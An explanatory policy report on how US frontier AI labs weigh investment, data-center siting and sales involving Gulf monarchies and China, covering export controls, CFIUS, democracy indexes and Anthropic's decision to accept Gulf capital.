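# How AI companies decide on money, data centers and customers from authoritarian states

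## What AI companies and authoritarian states want from each other

A frontier lab is a company that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models. The best-known American ones are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI. In the last few years these companies have begun doing large-scale business with authoritarian states, whose people cannot remove their rulers through free elections. Most of that business is with the monarchies of the Gulf, above all the United Arab Emirates (UAE), Saudi Arabia and Qatar. These monarchies have capital and energy to spare and want a place in the AI industry. China's position is very different because US law restricts much of what American companies may sell there.

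AI companies repeatedly have to decide whose money to accept, where to put data centers, and which firms and agencies may use their models. The US government influences many of these decisions through export controls and rules on foreign investment.

### Why a lab needs outsiders

A lab's largest cost is computing power, and it has to commit to that cost years before the revenue arrives. The clearest public figures come from the prospectus Anthropic filed in October 2026, before it listed its shares. *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026) reports that in the first half of 2026 the company took in $16.28 billion and spent $9.7 billion on computing and infrastructure for developing future models. The company has also promised to buy at least $475 billion of cloud computing, and up to $750 billion of computing including chip leases. The blogger Zvi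 Mowshowitz read the same filing and put the total at roughly $800 billion.

Anthropic's revenue was $16.8 billion in the third quarter, more than in the whole first half, according to *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026). Even at that rate, the amount Anthropic has promised to spend on cloud computing equals about seven years of revenue. It owes much of that money however little its customers use, while many of those customers can cut back or leave with little or no notice.

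The company still has plenty of cash. Mowshowitz counts $141 billion raised and $131 billion still on hand, and Al-Monitor's *What Anthropic's record $81 billion IPO means for Gulf investors* (2026) reports that the November listing brought in another $81.3 billion. Outside capital backs commitments that revenue can't yet cover. Few investors can invest on this scale, and several of those that can are Gulf states.

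The second thing AI companies need is electricity. Developers now measure large AI data centers in gigawatts, and one gigawatt is roughly the output of a large nuclear reactor. In many places, a new site waits years for a grid connection. A government that can quickly supply land, fuel and a connection therefore has something to offer even a lab with plenty of money.

AI companies also want customers. About 80% of Anthropic's first-half revenue came from businesses that pay according to use, so its growth depends heavily on large organizations using its models. In the Gulf, many of the largest organizations belong to the state.

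### From chip designer to user

Computing power reaches a lab through a long chain of companies. A designer such as Nvidia or AMD designs the chip with specialized software. A foundry, a factory that makes chips to other companies' designs, then produces it. The leading foundry is TSMC in Taiwan, which depends on manufacturing machines from the United States, the Netherlands and Japan. Other firms supply the fast memory that sits beside the processor and package the parts together. A cloud company or data center developer buys servers containing the finished chips and runs them in a building with enough power and cooling. Labs usually rent these machines. Anthropic's models, for example, run on chips in data centers owned by Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other providers. The lab uses the machines to train a model, which produces a very large set of learned numbers called the model weights.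 Anyone with a copy of the weights can run the model. Users normally have neither the chips nor the weights, and only send requests over a network and receive answers.

The US government can stop a transfer at nearly every link in the supply chain through export controls, which the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) runs. Cadence Design Systems pleaded guilty to exporting design software without a license and faced combined penalties and forfeitures of $140 million, according to the law firm Miller & Chevalier's *BIS Export Controls 2025 Year-in-Review and 2026 Mid-Year Update* (2026). BIS said Cadence had reason to know that its customer was an alias of China's National University of Defense Technology. In February 2026, Applied Materials agreed to pay about $252 million over manufacturing machines that it had assembled in South Korea and re-exported without a license.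 BIS's restrictions on high-bandwidth memory have covered all of China since December 2024.

Under the foreign direct product rule, BIS can also control certain items made entirely abroad if the maker used US technology, software or equipment. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025) describes this rule, which can apply to a foundry in Taiwan.

Until recently, export controls were weakest where a company used chips over a network without possessing them. On November 19, 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) began requiring licenses for advanced chips in data centers that provide "significant" computing power to Chinese companies, including companies based elsewhere whose ultimate parent is Chinese, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The bureau's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote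 Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) explains that remote use should not become a way around the limits on shipping chips. The newest controls cover finished models. In 2026 the Trump administration restricted foreign access to Anthropic's most advanced models, according to the American Action Forum's *Beyond Chips*.

### The Gulf's funds and companies

A few state-linked organizations handle most of the deals on the Gulf side. Several are sovereign wealth funds, which are state-owned investment funds.

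- MGX is Abu Dhabi's investment firm for AI. Its founding partners were Mubadala, one of the emirate's sovereign wealth funds, and G42. Varghese (2026), in *From data centres to $20b Anthropic gain*, reports that its first fund closed with $49 billion in commitments and that it has invested in Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI.
- G42 is an Abu Dhabi AI company that runs data centers and sells AI and cloud services.
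- The Qatar Investment Authority (QIA) is Qatar's sovereign wealth fund and an investor in Anthropic.
- The Public Investment Fund (PIF) is Saudi Arabia's sovereign wealth fund.
- Humain is the AI company that PIF set up in 2025 to build data centers and develop models. It planned to start a large global venture capital fund in 2026, according to Martin (2026), in *Saudi AI firm HUMAIN to launch giant global VC fund this year*.

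### Four kinds of dealing

A lab can take a state's money, build on its soil, sell to its companies, or serve its government.

AI companies usually take money from authoritarian states by selling shares to a state fund in a financing round. The company gets cash for computing, and the state gets a financial return. Abu Dhabi's MGX had a paper gain of about $20 billion on its Anthropic stake at the closing price on the company's first day of trading. MGX also owns parts of OpenAI and xAI, so Abu Dhabi doesn't have to guess which of the three will do best. A shareholder may also hope to learn early what is coming, or to find the company more receptive when it wants something else.

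Building on a state's soil means placing data centers there, whether the lab owns them or rents them from a local partner. Stargate UAE, OpenAI's project with G42 and others in Abu Dhabi, is the best-known case. The lab gets electricity and computing capacity, while the state gets investment from the construction and data centers within its borders and under its laws, whose capacity local firms and agencies may be able to use. The arrangement also exposes both sides to the region's wars. Martin reports that Humain has been "hardening" its data center defenses because the war with Iran threatens infrastructure.

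The third dealing, selling to a state's companies, looks the most like ordinary trade. In November 2026 OpenAI, G42 and the Abu Dhabi National Oil Company (ADNOC) announced a multiyear partnership to use AI across ADNOC's operations. ADNOC says it is the first energy company to adopt OpenAI Frontier, software for coordinating AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks rather than only answer questions (Al-Monitor, 2026, *OpenAI's Altman signs UAE energy, government deals amid Gulf funding push*). If this makes production cheaper, the state gains directly because it owns ADNOC. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that AI "is going to transform the economics of the energy world" (Stanciuc, 2026, *OpenAI Abu Dhabi deals put AI to work on permits and investments*).

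Government customers range from tax offices to armies. The work that Abu Dhabi advertises is relatively benign. Stanciuc describes agreements that range from government permits to Mubadala's investments. *Sheikh Khaled meets Sam Altman, witnesses signing of agreements with OpenAI* (2026), the UAE state news agency's account in Gulf News, stresses the emirate's progress in bringing AI into public services. The state can work faster and do more with the officials it has. But a model that reads permit applications can also read intercepted messages, so it matters much more which agency uses the model, and for what task, than it does when a company sells software to a retailer.

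US export law distinguishes state companies from the government, though the line is not always obvious because the same rulers may control both. In July 2026, BIS cleared UAE government agencies to receive advanced chips without a license but excluded state-owned corporations. The approval therefore does not cover an oil company like ADNOC.

These deals tend to come together. On November 2, 2026, Altman signed agreements on energy, government and investment in Abu Dhabi while the crown prince watched. At the time, Gulf funds were reportedly discussing taking part in a new OpenAI financing round of $20 billion to $30 billion (Lee, 2026, *OpenAI expands Abu Dhabi partnerships across energy, government, investment*). G42 is a founding partner of the fund that invests in OpenAI, a partner in the ADNOC deal and a company with US approval to receive advanced chips. A lab that wants to accept one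 deal and refuse another may therefore have to discuss both with the same people.

### Export licenses and investment reviews

An export license is a government document that permits a specific export of goods or technology. About 95% of exported items don't need one, according to the International Trade Administration's *U.S. Export Licenses*, a government guide for businesses. The rest are mostly weapons, which have their own rules, and dual-use items, which include advanced AI chips. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Policy Guidance* defines dual-use items as having mainly commercial uses but possible military ones.

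The Export Administration Regulations (EAR) apply to these items. The exporter first finds out how the regulations classify the product, then checks where it is going, who will receive it and what they will do with it. A change in any one of these can create a license requirement. The regulations sort destinations into Country Groups, so the same chip may not need a license for one country but need one for another. If a license is required, the exporter applies to BIS, which may start from a presumption of approval, a presumption of denial, or no presumption. License exceptions let certain exports go ahead without an application if the exporter meets the conditions.

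While BIS oversees exports, the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), an interagency body, reviews foreign investments for their effect on national security. The Treasury secretary chairs it, and the secretaries of state, defense and commerce are among its nine members. It can examine takeovers and some minority stakes in companies that work with critical technologies, critical infrastructure or sensitive personal data. CFIUS can negotiate conditions on a deal, but only the president can prohibit one. Presidents have done so 11 times, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS)* (2026), while the committee reviewed 347 filings in 2025 alone. Outsiders often can't tell whether CFIUS has reviewed a deal, because the committee doesn't publicly confirm or deny that it has received a filing, according to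 the U.S. Department of the Treasury's *The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS)*.

### Why China and the Gulf get different treatment

China is in Country Group D:5, the list of states under a US arms embargo. The case for restricting its access to chips rests on two Chinese policies that the Congressional Research Service describes. One is military-civil fusion, through which the government seeks to put commercial advances in chips and AI to military use. This makes it hard to trust a buyer's promise of civilian use, and BIS has had trouble inspecting licensed buyers in China. The other is a 2014 industrial policy to build a world-leading Chinese chip industry at every stage of the supply chain by 2030. US controls aim to slow both, but they aren't a complete ban. In December 2025, President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell its second-best AI chip, the H200,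 to China in exchange for a payment to the US government, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Legal Authority for Export Controls and Tariffs on Semiconductor Chips* (2026).

The Gulf monarchies are US security partners. In July 2026 BIS moved the UAE into Country Group A:5, the most favored group. *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026), published in the Federal Register, gives reasons that include decades of cooperation against Iran, the country's status since 2024 as a Major Defense Partner, its position as the largest US trading partner in the Middle East, and more than $1 trillion of investment in the United States. BIS also credited the UAE with building its own export control system. The change fits a wider US aim, which the administration announced in July 2025, of selling American chips, models and software "to all countries willing to join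 America's AI alliance". Even with the new status, recipients outside the government still need a license or a place on an approved list to get chips. The 2026 rule did not extend the status to Saudi Arabia or Qatar.

The main US worry about the Gulf is diversion, where controlled chips or technology reach a user or use that BIS did not authorize. The UAE is a shipping and trading hub, and the American Security Project, a Washington think tank, warns that poorly guarded cooperation could let American chips and data flow on to China. BIS keeps an export control officer in the UAE partly for this reason. In its published case for the July change, BIS discusses defense, trade, investment and the control of goods, but not how the country's rulers hold power.

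## Sorting states: by how they are ruled, whose side they are on, or what they do

A company writing its own policy could sort states by regime type, meaning how their rulers hold power, by alignment with the United States, or by conduct, meaning what a government does with its power and the technology it gets. Each test would stop some deals that the other two would allow. A company that never says which test it uses can justify almost any deal afterwards.

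### Regime type

The main argument for considering regime type is that a government that voters, courts and the press can't restrain may behave well when a deal is signed and still put a model or a data center to a very different use five years later. A contract is weak protection when that government controls the local courts, and it can also give orders to private firms. Anthropic's *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (2025) argues that companies under the control of authoritarian states can face legal demands to share data or help intelligence services, wherever they operate and whatever their staff would prefer.

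Regime type is also the easiest of the three to measure from outside, because two organizations publish scores every year. Varieties of Democracy (V-Dem), a research project based at the University of Gothenburg, draws on more than 4,200 country experts and other scholars. Its main measure, the Liberal Democracy Index, runs from 0 to 1. The electoral part covers free and fair elections and the freedom to speak, publish and form parties. The liberal part covers the rule of law, civil liberties and the limits that courts and legislatures place on the executive. In the latest edition, which covers 2025, scores range from 0.88 for Denmark to 0.01 for Eritrea. *Democracy Report 2026* (Nord, Altman and colleagues, 2026) gives China 0.04, Saudi Arabia 0.05, the UAE 0.08 and Qatar 0.09.

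The Gulf states' small lead over China comes from the liberal part of the score, not the electoral part. Qatar scores 0.35 on the liberal part, against China's 0.14, but 0.03 on the electoral part, against China's 0.07. A company that cares mainly about whether a court might uphold its contract could reasonably look at the liberal part separately.

The same report sorts countries into four categories:

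- Closed autocracies hold no multiparty elections for the executive.
- Electoral autocracies hold them, but without enough freedom to make them fair.
- Electoral democracies have free and fair elections.
- Liberal democracies also have effective limits on the executive and equality before the law.

These categories work badly as thresholds for a company. A lab that dealt only with liberal democracies would have to refuse Canada, the United Kingdom and the United States, which are all now electoral democracies on this measure. Refusing every autocracy would rule out countries with about 74% of the world's people, including India, Indonesia and Mexico. Refusing only closed autocracies would exclude Morocco, which scores 0.25, but admit Russia, which scores 0.06 but still holds multiparty elections of a sort. In a commentary printed with the report, four of V-Dem's five principal investigators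 call the breakpoints between categories "arbitrary". A cutoff based on the score itself would not admit Russia while excluding Morocco, but the company would have to justify the number it chose.

Freedom House, a Washington nonprofit, scores countries out of 100, with up to 40 points for political rights and 60 for civil liberties. Outside analysts score each country using local research, news reports and other sources. Expert advisers then check their conclusions, and both groups and the staff agree on the final scores by consensus, according to the Global Democracy Coalition's *Freedom in the World Report 2026*. Freedom House's *Countries and Territories* gives China and Saudi Arabia 9 points each, the UAE 18 and Qatar 25, and rates all four "Not Free". The United States gets 81 and is still "Free", although L'Orient Today's *US earns its lowest ever score on freedom index* reports that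 this is a record low.

Freedom House and V-Dem, which is based in Sweden, reach the same verdict on the Gulf monarchies. A Gulf government might object that Freedom House is American. It historically received US government funding, which President Trump has sharply reduced, but it pays for this particular report entirely from private donations.

The two indexes differ much more in the middle of the scale. V-Dem puts Singapore (0.36) ahead of India (0.26), while Freedom House puts India (62) well ahead of Singapore (48). A company's choice of index therefore determines which of the two ranks higher, but it makes almost no difference for China and the three Gulf monarchies.

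The worst flaw of a regime test is that it leaves out what a deal is for. A company using one would treat a model that reads scans in a Qatari hospital the same as one that reads messages for Qatar's security services. It would also approve a democracy's spy agency as a customer without asking how the agency plans to use the model.

### Alignment with the United States

The best argument for an alignment test is that if the main danger is a rival's army or intelligence service getting advanced AI, whether a state works with that rival matters more than whether it holds elections. The US government also has intelligence about smuggling and espionage that no company can match, and it can punish a partner government that breaks its promises in ways that a lab acting alone cannot. In its November rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), the Bureau of Industry and Security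 warns that countries that tolerate evasion could face import restrictions or a lower status under US export controls.

The Country Groups are one available way to sort states, though they were designed for a different purpose. In the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Supplement No. 1 to Part 740*, Groups A:1 to A:4 mostly list the members of international arrangements for controlling arms, missile technology, chemical and biological items, and nuclear supplies. Group D lists countries by reason for caution, and the State Department decides which countries belong in D:5.

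These lists therefore correspond only roughly to which states are friendly to the US, and hardly at all to which are free. Taiwan is a US partner and scores 93 with Freedom House, but it is in a Group D category because of chemical and biological controls. Türkiye, which scores 32 and is rated Not Free, is in A:5 along with the UAE, another unfree state.

The US list of foreign adversaries is closer to a list of opponents. *Determination of foreign adversaries*, in the online Code of Federal Regulations (eCFR), names China (including Hong Kong and Macau), Cuba, Iran, North Korea, Russia and the Venezuelan politician Nicolás Maduro. The commerce secretary chooses them for a long-term pattern or serious instances of conduct "significantly adverse" to US national security or the safety of Americans, so a government can treat its own citizens terribly and stay off the list. V-Dem classes all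 the countries involved as autocracies, but most of the 92 autocracies it counts aren't on the list.

The list also applies only to one set of rules on information and communications technology, and other agencies keep their own versions. The Justice Department's list for rules on sensitive personal data, also in the eCFR, names Venezuela rather than Maduro. That difference could matter after a change of government, so a company that borrows one of these lists should say which one.

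An alignment test is weakest at protecting people from a friendly government. The Federal Register notice does not make the UAE's new status depend on how the country treats dissidents. Alignment can also change quickly for reasons that have little to do with a customer. On November 19, 2026, BIS began requiring licenses for advanced chips going to Singapore, Indonesia, Malaysia, Thailand and Brazil because of the risk of diversion, with an exemption for US-headquartered companies that meet reporting conditions. Four days later, the Commerce Department agreed to authorize up to 300,000 advanced chips for Qatar through 2028. According to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Commerce Department Announces SI Partnership Deal with Qatar* (2026), up to 200,000 of them are for data centers that US companies operate and up to 100,000 are for Qatar's national AI company.

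Both decisions make sense if the only concern is where chips end up. The Qatari deal includes controls on physical and remote access, customer checks, and monitoring by BIS. But a company that used US policy as a moral guide would have become more wary of Singapore and more comfortable with Qatar, an absolute monarchy, within the same few days.

### Conduct

A conduct test deals directly with what people fear: repression, surveillance, spying and passing technology to others. It can also distinguish between parts of a state, so a lab could sell to a health ministry but refuse the secret police. Neither of the other tests would lead it to do this. A conduct test also applies the same standard to democracies. Biddle (2026), in *Anthropic Says We Must Stop Authoritarian AI*, points out that the United States already uses AI for intelligence and military work and, in his view, to repress ethnic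 minorities.

Human rights reporting is the main source of information on how a government treats people. Freedom House's *United Arab Emirates* gives the country one point out of four on each of four questions: freedom of movement, property and business rights, personal social freedoms, and equality of opportunity together with freedom from economic exploitation. Freedom House gives Qatar the same scores. The question on opportunity and exploitation is directly relevant to any lab that hires contractors to build a data center in either country. Sanad's *Freedom House*, a rights group's summary of Freedom House's findings on Saudi Arabia, describes extensive surveillance and the criminalization of dissent. Freedom House publishes a separate internet freedom score, which reflects censorship and violations of users' rights.

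For evidence of technology being passed on, companies can use a different kind of record, the Entity List. The US Bureau of Industry and Security keeps this list of companies and other organizations that the US government considers a threat to its security or foreign policy interests. An update (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2025) took effect in September 2025, and PRIA's *U.S. Blacklists 32 Firms from China, India Over Security Fears* counts 23 additions in China, two in the UAE and one each in India and Singapore. One batch of additions is weak evidence about a whole country, and a listing doesn't prove that a government was involved. But a company can use the list to turn away a suspicious buyer without turning away everyone in the same state.

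Facts about a country still don't tell a company what to do about a particular sale. The UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, which the UN Human Rights Council endorsed in 2011, offer a procedure. They aren't legally binding, but they are the usual reference for what a responsible company should do. Their due diligence process has four steps:

1. Assess the actual and potential harm to people, including harm through customers and suppliers, and consult those who might be affected.
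2. Act on the findings by changing the deal, adding safeguards or refusing it.
3. Track whether those measures work.
4. Communicate how the company is dealing with the harm.

A lab considering a contract with an interior ministry would begin by considering the people the ministry might use the model against, such as dissidents or migrant workers. If it couldn't address every risk at once, it would start with the most severe, judged by how grave the harm is, how many people it affects and whether it can be undone. After the sale, the lab would need some way to see how the ministry was using the model. If the ministry misused it, the lab would be expected to use whatever influence it had to stop the misuse and, if that failed, consider ending the contract.

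The procedure is hardest to follow in the most dangerous cases. Consulting affected people is difficult when criticizing the government is a crime. Surveillance is designed to be secret, and a security agency is unlikely to let a foreign company inspect its work. A very closed state can even appear to have a better record than a more open one, because fewer journalists and researchers can work there. Proof of abuse tends to emerge after the harm is done. The company collecting the evidence also wants the sale, and it can end up citing its due diligence to justify accepting every customer.

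### Six states, three tests

India is the backsliding democracy in this comparison. V-Dem now classifies it as an electoral autocracy, and its score has fallen substantially over the past ten years. The last two columns are only partial evidence of conduct and don't measure foreign spying.

| State | V-Dem (0–1) | Freedom House (0–100) | Position on US lists | Internet freedom (0–100) | Entity List additions, September 2025 |
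|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| China | 0.04, closed autocracy | 9, Not Free | D:5; foreign adversary | 9 | 23 |
| UAE | 0.08, closed autocracy | 18, Not Free | A:5 | 28 | 2 |
| Saudi Arabia | 0.05, closed autocracy | 9, Not Free | D:3 and D:4 (chemical and biological, missile technology) | 25 | 0 |
| Qatar | 0.09, closed autocracy | 25, Not Free | D:3 and D:4; chip deal since November 2026 | Not scored | 0 |
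| Singapore | 0.36, electoral autocracy | 48, Partly Free | On a favored Group A list; chip licenses since November 2026 | 53 | 1 |
| India | 0.26, electoral autocracy | 62, Partly Free | A:5, as Wiggin and Dana note | 51 | 1 |

China fails all three tests, so companies rarely have to say which one they are using when they argue about China, but they do have to when they argue about the Gulf states. The UAE fails on regime type and passes on alignment, and its result on conduct depends heavily on which agency is buying and what for. The difference between the tests is even clearer with Saudi Arabia, which Freedom House rates the same as China. A lab that refuses China because of how it is governed has no obvious reason to accept Saudi Arabia, while a lab that refuses China because it is an adversary of the United States does have one.

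Singapore and India are far freer than the Gulf monarchies and have good relations with Washington, but V-Dem still classifies both as autocracies. Singapore's record as a government is also little help to BIS in predicting whether a trading company there will resell chips. A company worried about diversion needs to examine the buyer and its owners, whatever it thinks of the state.

One sensible way to combine the tests is to use each for a different purpose. US law sets the minimum, since a lab can't deal with a state or company that the law puts off limits. Regime type could then set the burden of proof. In a closed autocracy, a lab should assume that nobody inside the country can hold the government to its promises. The lab would use evidence about conduct to decide which agencies and uses are acceptable. The drawback is that each step gives a company that wants a deal another chance to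 justify it. Outside evidence is poorest for police, intelligence and military customers. A flat refusal to serve them in closed autocracies is probably easier to keep and easier for outsiders to check.

### Whether "democratic" AI means democratic states

AI companies often describe their work as helping democracies. Anthropic wrote in its May 2026 policy paper, which Biddle quotes, that "democracies, not authoritarian regimes, must lead in AI development and deployment". In its 2025 sales announcement, it promised that AI would advance "democratic interests".

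The sales rule covers places where Anthropic doesn't offer its products, for what the company calls legal, regulatory and security reasons, and companies controlled by owners in those places. The announcement mentions no democracy score or other measure of regime type, and China is the only restricted country it names. Yet its main argument, that authoritarian states can force companies to cooperate, would seem to apply in Abu Dhabi and Riyadh as well. Another phrase in the announcement, "US and allied strategic interests", describes the criterion better than regime type does.

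Biddle goes further and accuses Anthropic of a double standard, because Abu Dhabi owns part of the company. Anthropic could reasonably reply that being a small shareholder doesn't entitle Abu Dhabi to use a model for repression, and that money from a friendly monarchy could help American companies stay ahead of China. But this reply depends on whose side Abu Dhabi is on, not on how it is ruled, so it would not satisfy someone who had taken the word "democratic" literally.

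OpenAI has the same difficulty. Biddle writes that OpenAI has made much the same case about China, while its largest project in an authoritarian state, Stargate UAE, is in a country that Freedom House scores at 18 out of 100 for freedom. Either lab could resolve the inconsistency by saying "allied" where it now says "democratic" or, at much greater cost, by judging Gulf states by how they are ruled.

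### What a usable rule has to settle

The team that will get credit for a deal shouldn't be the one that applies the rule to it. A company that relies on alignment leaves the decision to the US government, and one that relies on regime scores leaves most of it to outside experts. A conduct test leaves far more to the company's own judgment, so it needs a reviewer who can block a deal and has to write down the reasons. A company that uses regime scores may also need permission, since Freedom House requires commercial users to get it before using its data.

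How often a company needs to review its classification of states depends on the measure it uses. Both indexes are published once a year, and their 2026 editions cover only the period up to the end of 2025, so a company that consults them in December 2026 sees conditions from almost a year earlier. This delay usually matters little. V-Dem's principal investigators found no statistically significant change from 2024 to 2025 in the liberal democracy scores of 175 out of 179 countries. But after Guinea-Bissau's military seized power in 2025, a company waiting for the next edition would have relied on badly outdated information. A company that reviews annually therefore also needs to review after coups, wars and sudden crackdowns.

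US lists need closer watching. The commerce secretary can change the foreign adversary list without notice or public comment, and a change takes effect as soon as the government publishes it. The November chip rule became public only three days before it took effect, according to Morrison Foerster.

The hardest question is what to do about existing deals when a state changes category. An amendment to the adversary list also covers pending transactions. The remote access rule is more lenient and gives data centers already serving Chinese companies 90 days to get a license. A lab could similarly stop new deals at once and wind down old ones on a schedule written into each contract. This works much less well for a data center, which the lab can't move, than for a customer using a model over a network, so the lab needs to decide before construction what it would do if the state's status changed.

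Small changes in a country's score shouldn't trigger any of this. V-Dem recalculates its whole dataset every year, including past scores, so a country can cross a threshold because the data improved, even if nothing changed there. Requiring a country to be across the threshold for two consecutive editions would prevent most false alarms. The rule should work in both directions, so that a state that improves can regain access. Freedom House, for example, upgraded Bolivia, Malawi and Fiji to "Free" in its latest edition.

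A company using a regime test also has to decide whether the test covers the United States. The US score on V-Dem's index fell from 0.75 to 0.57 in 2025, the largest one-year decline in the country's history. The score is still far above any Gulf state's, but a lab that applied its rule abroad and exempted its own government would be using an alignment test instead. An American company can't escape US jurisdiction, but it can decide in advance which government contracts it would refuse if the decline continued.

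## Deciding whether to take an authoritarian state's money

Anthropic has refused money from one Gulf monarchy and accepted it from two others. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave his reasons in unusual detail in a leaked memo, so Anthropic is a good case for examining a decision that OpenAI and xAI have also had to make.

### The FTX shares

The crypto exchange FTX paid $500 million for Anthropic shares in 2021 and collapsed the next year. Its bankruptcy estate was left with about 8% of Anthropic to sell. In March 2024, while bankers were looking for buyers, Anthropic ruled out Saudi investors. The Block, a crypto news site, cites a CNBC report in which an anonymous source said Anthropic's executives gave national security as the reason.

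That month the estate sold two-thirds of its stake to about two dozen investors for $880 million. The biggest buyer was ATIC Third International Investment Company, a fund owned by the government of Abu Dhabi. It paid $500 million for 16,664,167 shares, according to DatacenterDynamics, a trade publication. Those shares amounted to roughly 3% of Anthropic.

National security alone doesn't explain why Saudi buyers were unacceptable but buyers from Abu Dhabi were not. Both governments are closed autocracies that the United States treats as partners. Executives may have had a specific worry about Saudi Arabia that they kept private. But if Anthropic had enough influence over the sale to keep Saudi buyers out, it could presumably have objected to buyers from Abu Dhabi too.

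The sale brought Anthropic no cash, because the $500 million went to FTX's estate. Shortly before Anthropic's listing, *Sam Bankman-Fried’s former employer Jane Street could share in $35 billion windfall* (Grigera Naón, 2026) reported that the buyers of FTX's shares could together gain $35 billion. Abu Dhabi's ATIC bought a little under two-fifths of FTX's stake, so its part of that gain would be about $13 billion if it kept the shares. An authoritarian government may therefore have made one of its largest profits on a frontier lab without giving the lab any money.

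### Amodei's memo

In May 2025, Sam Altman and Elon Musk joined President Trump at a meeting with the Saudi crown prince, but Anthropic's leaders did not attend. Two months later, Amodei told staff in a Slack message obtained by WIRED that Anthropic would seek investment from the UAE and Qatar. *Anthropic to Seek Gulf state Investments* (Oladimeji, 2025) dates the message to July 20.

His argument has four steps:

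1. The Middle East has "easily $100B or more" to invest, and a lab without access to that capital will find it much harder to stay at the frontier.
2. Anthropic had pushed for a ban on large data centers in the region, because without one, companies would compete to get closer to Gulf governments. The push failed. Rivals were now willing to run their largest training jobs there, which put Anthropic at a disadvantage.
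3. The real danger is giving authoritarian governments control of the AI "supply chain", meaning chips and large computing clusters. They could use it to gain military dominance or leverage over democracies.
4. Anthropic should therefore accept a "narrowly scoped, purely financial investment", refuse the rest, and "hold firm" if investors ask for more.

Amodei admitted several downsides. The deals would probably enrich "dictators", and he was "not thrilled about it". But he thought a company could hardly operate on the principle that no bad person may ever profit from its success. Investors could also gain "soft power" through the promise of money in later rounds. Anthropic would take part in an erosion of standards it had tried to prevent, and the press would call the company hypocritical.

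The memo makes more sense given Anthropic's finances at the time. The Gulf capital Amodei had in mind was worth more than the company, which had raised $3.5 billion in March 2025 at a valuation of $61.5 billion. That price baffled the backers of one venture firm that invested, according to *How Three Investors Turned Early Anthropic Bets Into a 15x IPO Windfall* (Faisal, 2026).

The message left Saudi Arabia's position unclear. WIRED notes that Anthropic hadn't said whether its 2024 refusal still stood.

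### The record since then

MGX already owned shares in Anthropic when it co-led a $30 billion round in the first half of 2026, Varghese reports. QIA, also an existing investor, joined the $65 billion round that followed in May, according to Zawya's *Qatar’s QIA doubles down on Anthropic in $65bln funding round*. MGX invested in that round too and bought more shares at the November listing.

| Lab | Gulf investor | Deal | Size |
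|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | ATIC Third (Abu Dhabi) | Bought FTX's shares, March 2024 | $500 million, all from ATIC |
| Anthropic | Damac (private company, Dubai) | Bought FTX's shares, July 2024 | About $50 million, all from Damac |
| Anthropic | MGX | Co-led a round at a $380 billion valuation, first half of 2026 | $30 billion from all investors |
| Anthropic | MGX and QIA | Joined a round at a $965 billion valuation, May 2026 | $65 billion from all investors |
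| Anthropic | MGX | Bought more shares at the listing, November 2026 | $81.3 billion from all investors |
| OpenAI | MGX | Co-led a round, its fifth follow-on investment | $122 billion from all investors |
| xAI | MGX | Joined a round | $20 billion from all investors |

MGX's $20 billion paper gain when Anthropic listed means it owned over 1% of the company. The Chinese news outlet 界面's *Anthropic创纪录IPO助阿布扎比AI投资机构MGX浮盈200亿美元* (2026) reports that this stake makes MGX one of the largest institutional shareholders, excluding the founders and strategic partners such as cloud companies.

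OpenAI has a longer relationship with MGX. It announced its $500 billion Stargate project in January 2025 with MGX's backing, six months before Amodei wrote his memo. xAI has also taken money from QIA and from Saudi investors, so it has drawn on more Gulf states than the other two labs. xAI now belongs to SpaceX, in which MGX also owns shares.

Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Meta can pay for much of their AI work from the profits of older businesses, so they don't depend on a state fund to build their next data center and are freer to refuse a particular investor. But they still look for outside money. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (June 2026) reported that Google planned to raise $80 billion for AI. Isomorphic Labs, a drug discovery company that grew out of Google's DeepMind, has taken money from MGX twice. All four companies are also publicly listed, so any sovereign wealth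 fund, including an authoritarian state's, can buy their shares on the open market.

### If others accept anyway

Abu Dhabi could own part of the AI industry without investing in Anthropic. If Anthropic had refused its money, Abu Dhabi's MGX would still have had stakes in OpenAI and xAI, and it might have invested the money in one of them instead. Refusing would have left Anthropic with less money, and perhaps its rivals with more, while barely changing Abu Dhabi's position. This is a serious argument for accepting, and it applies equally to OpenAI and xAI.

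But Anthropic could also replace MGX. Four American firms led the $65 billion round, according to the Washington Examiner's *AI giant Anthropic files to go public*. At the listing, investors ordered close to seven times the shares on offer, Bloomberg reported in a story carried by Gulf News. Investors often order more than they expect to get, so the real demand was probably lower, but someone else would almost certainly have bought the shares MGX bought. Refusing MGX's money by then would have cost Anthropic very little, though it would also have achieved little directly.

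The indirect effects then matter more. Amodei's case for accepting the money relied partly on what "the median position across the other companies" had become, and Anthropic's decision moved that position. The next lab to consider Gulf money can point out that even the company that campaigned hardest against Gulf data centers took the money. Refusing would have given critics inside other labs an example to cite and made Anthropic more credible when it asked Washington to restrict everyone.

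It's hard to say how much that example would have influenced other labs. OpenAI and xAI had strong reasons to take the money, and there's no sign that Anthropic's absence from the Saudi meeting in May 2025 made either of them hesitate. I doubt one lab's refusal would change much unless governments or several other labs joined it.

Another problem with relying on what others do is that the same reasoning would have allowed Anthropic to train its largest models in the Gulf, since rivals were willing to train theirs there. Amodei rejected that conclusion because he distinguished between money and infrastructure. His case therefore depends on whether that distinction is justified.

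### Keeping money apart from infrastructure

A government with a large cluster on its own soil might be able to seize the chips or copy model weights from the servers, while a shareholder in Abu Dhabi can't do either to a data center in Texas. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) also reserves control of the company for its founders and a trust, so buying shares gives MGX little formal power. Amodei was right that the two kinds of deal carry very different risks.

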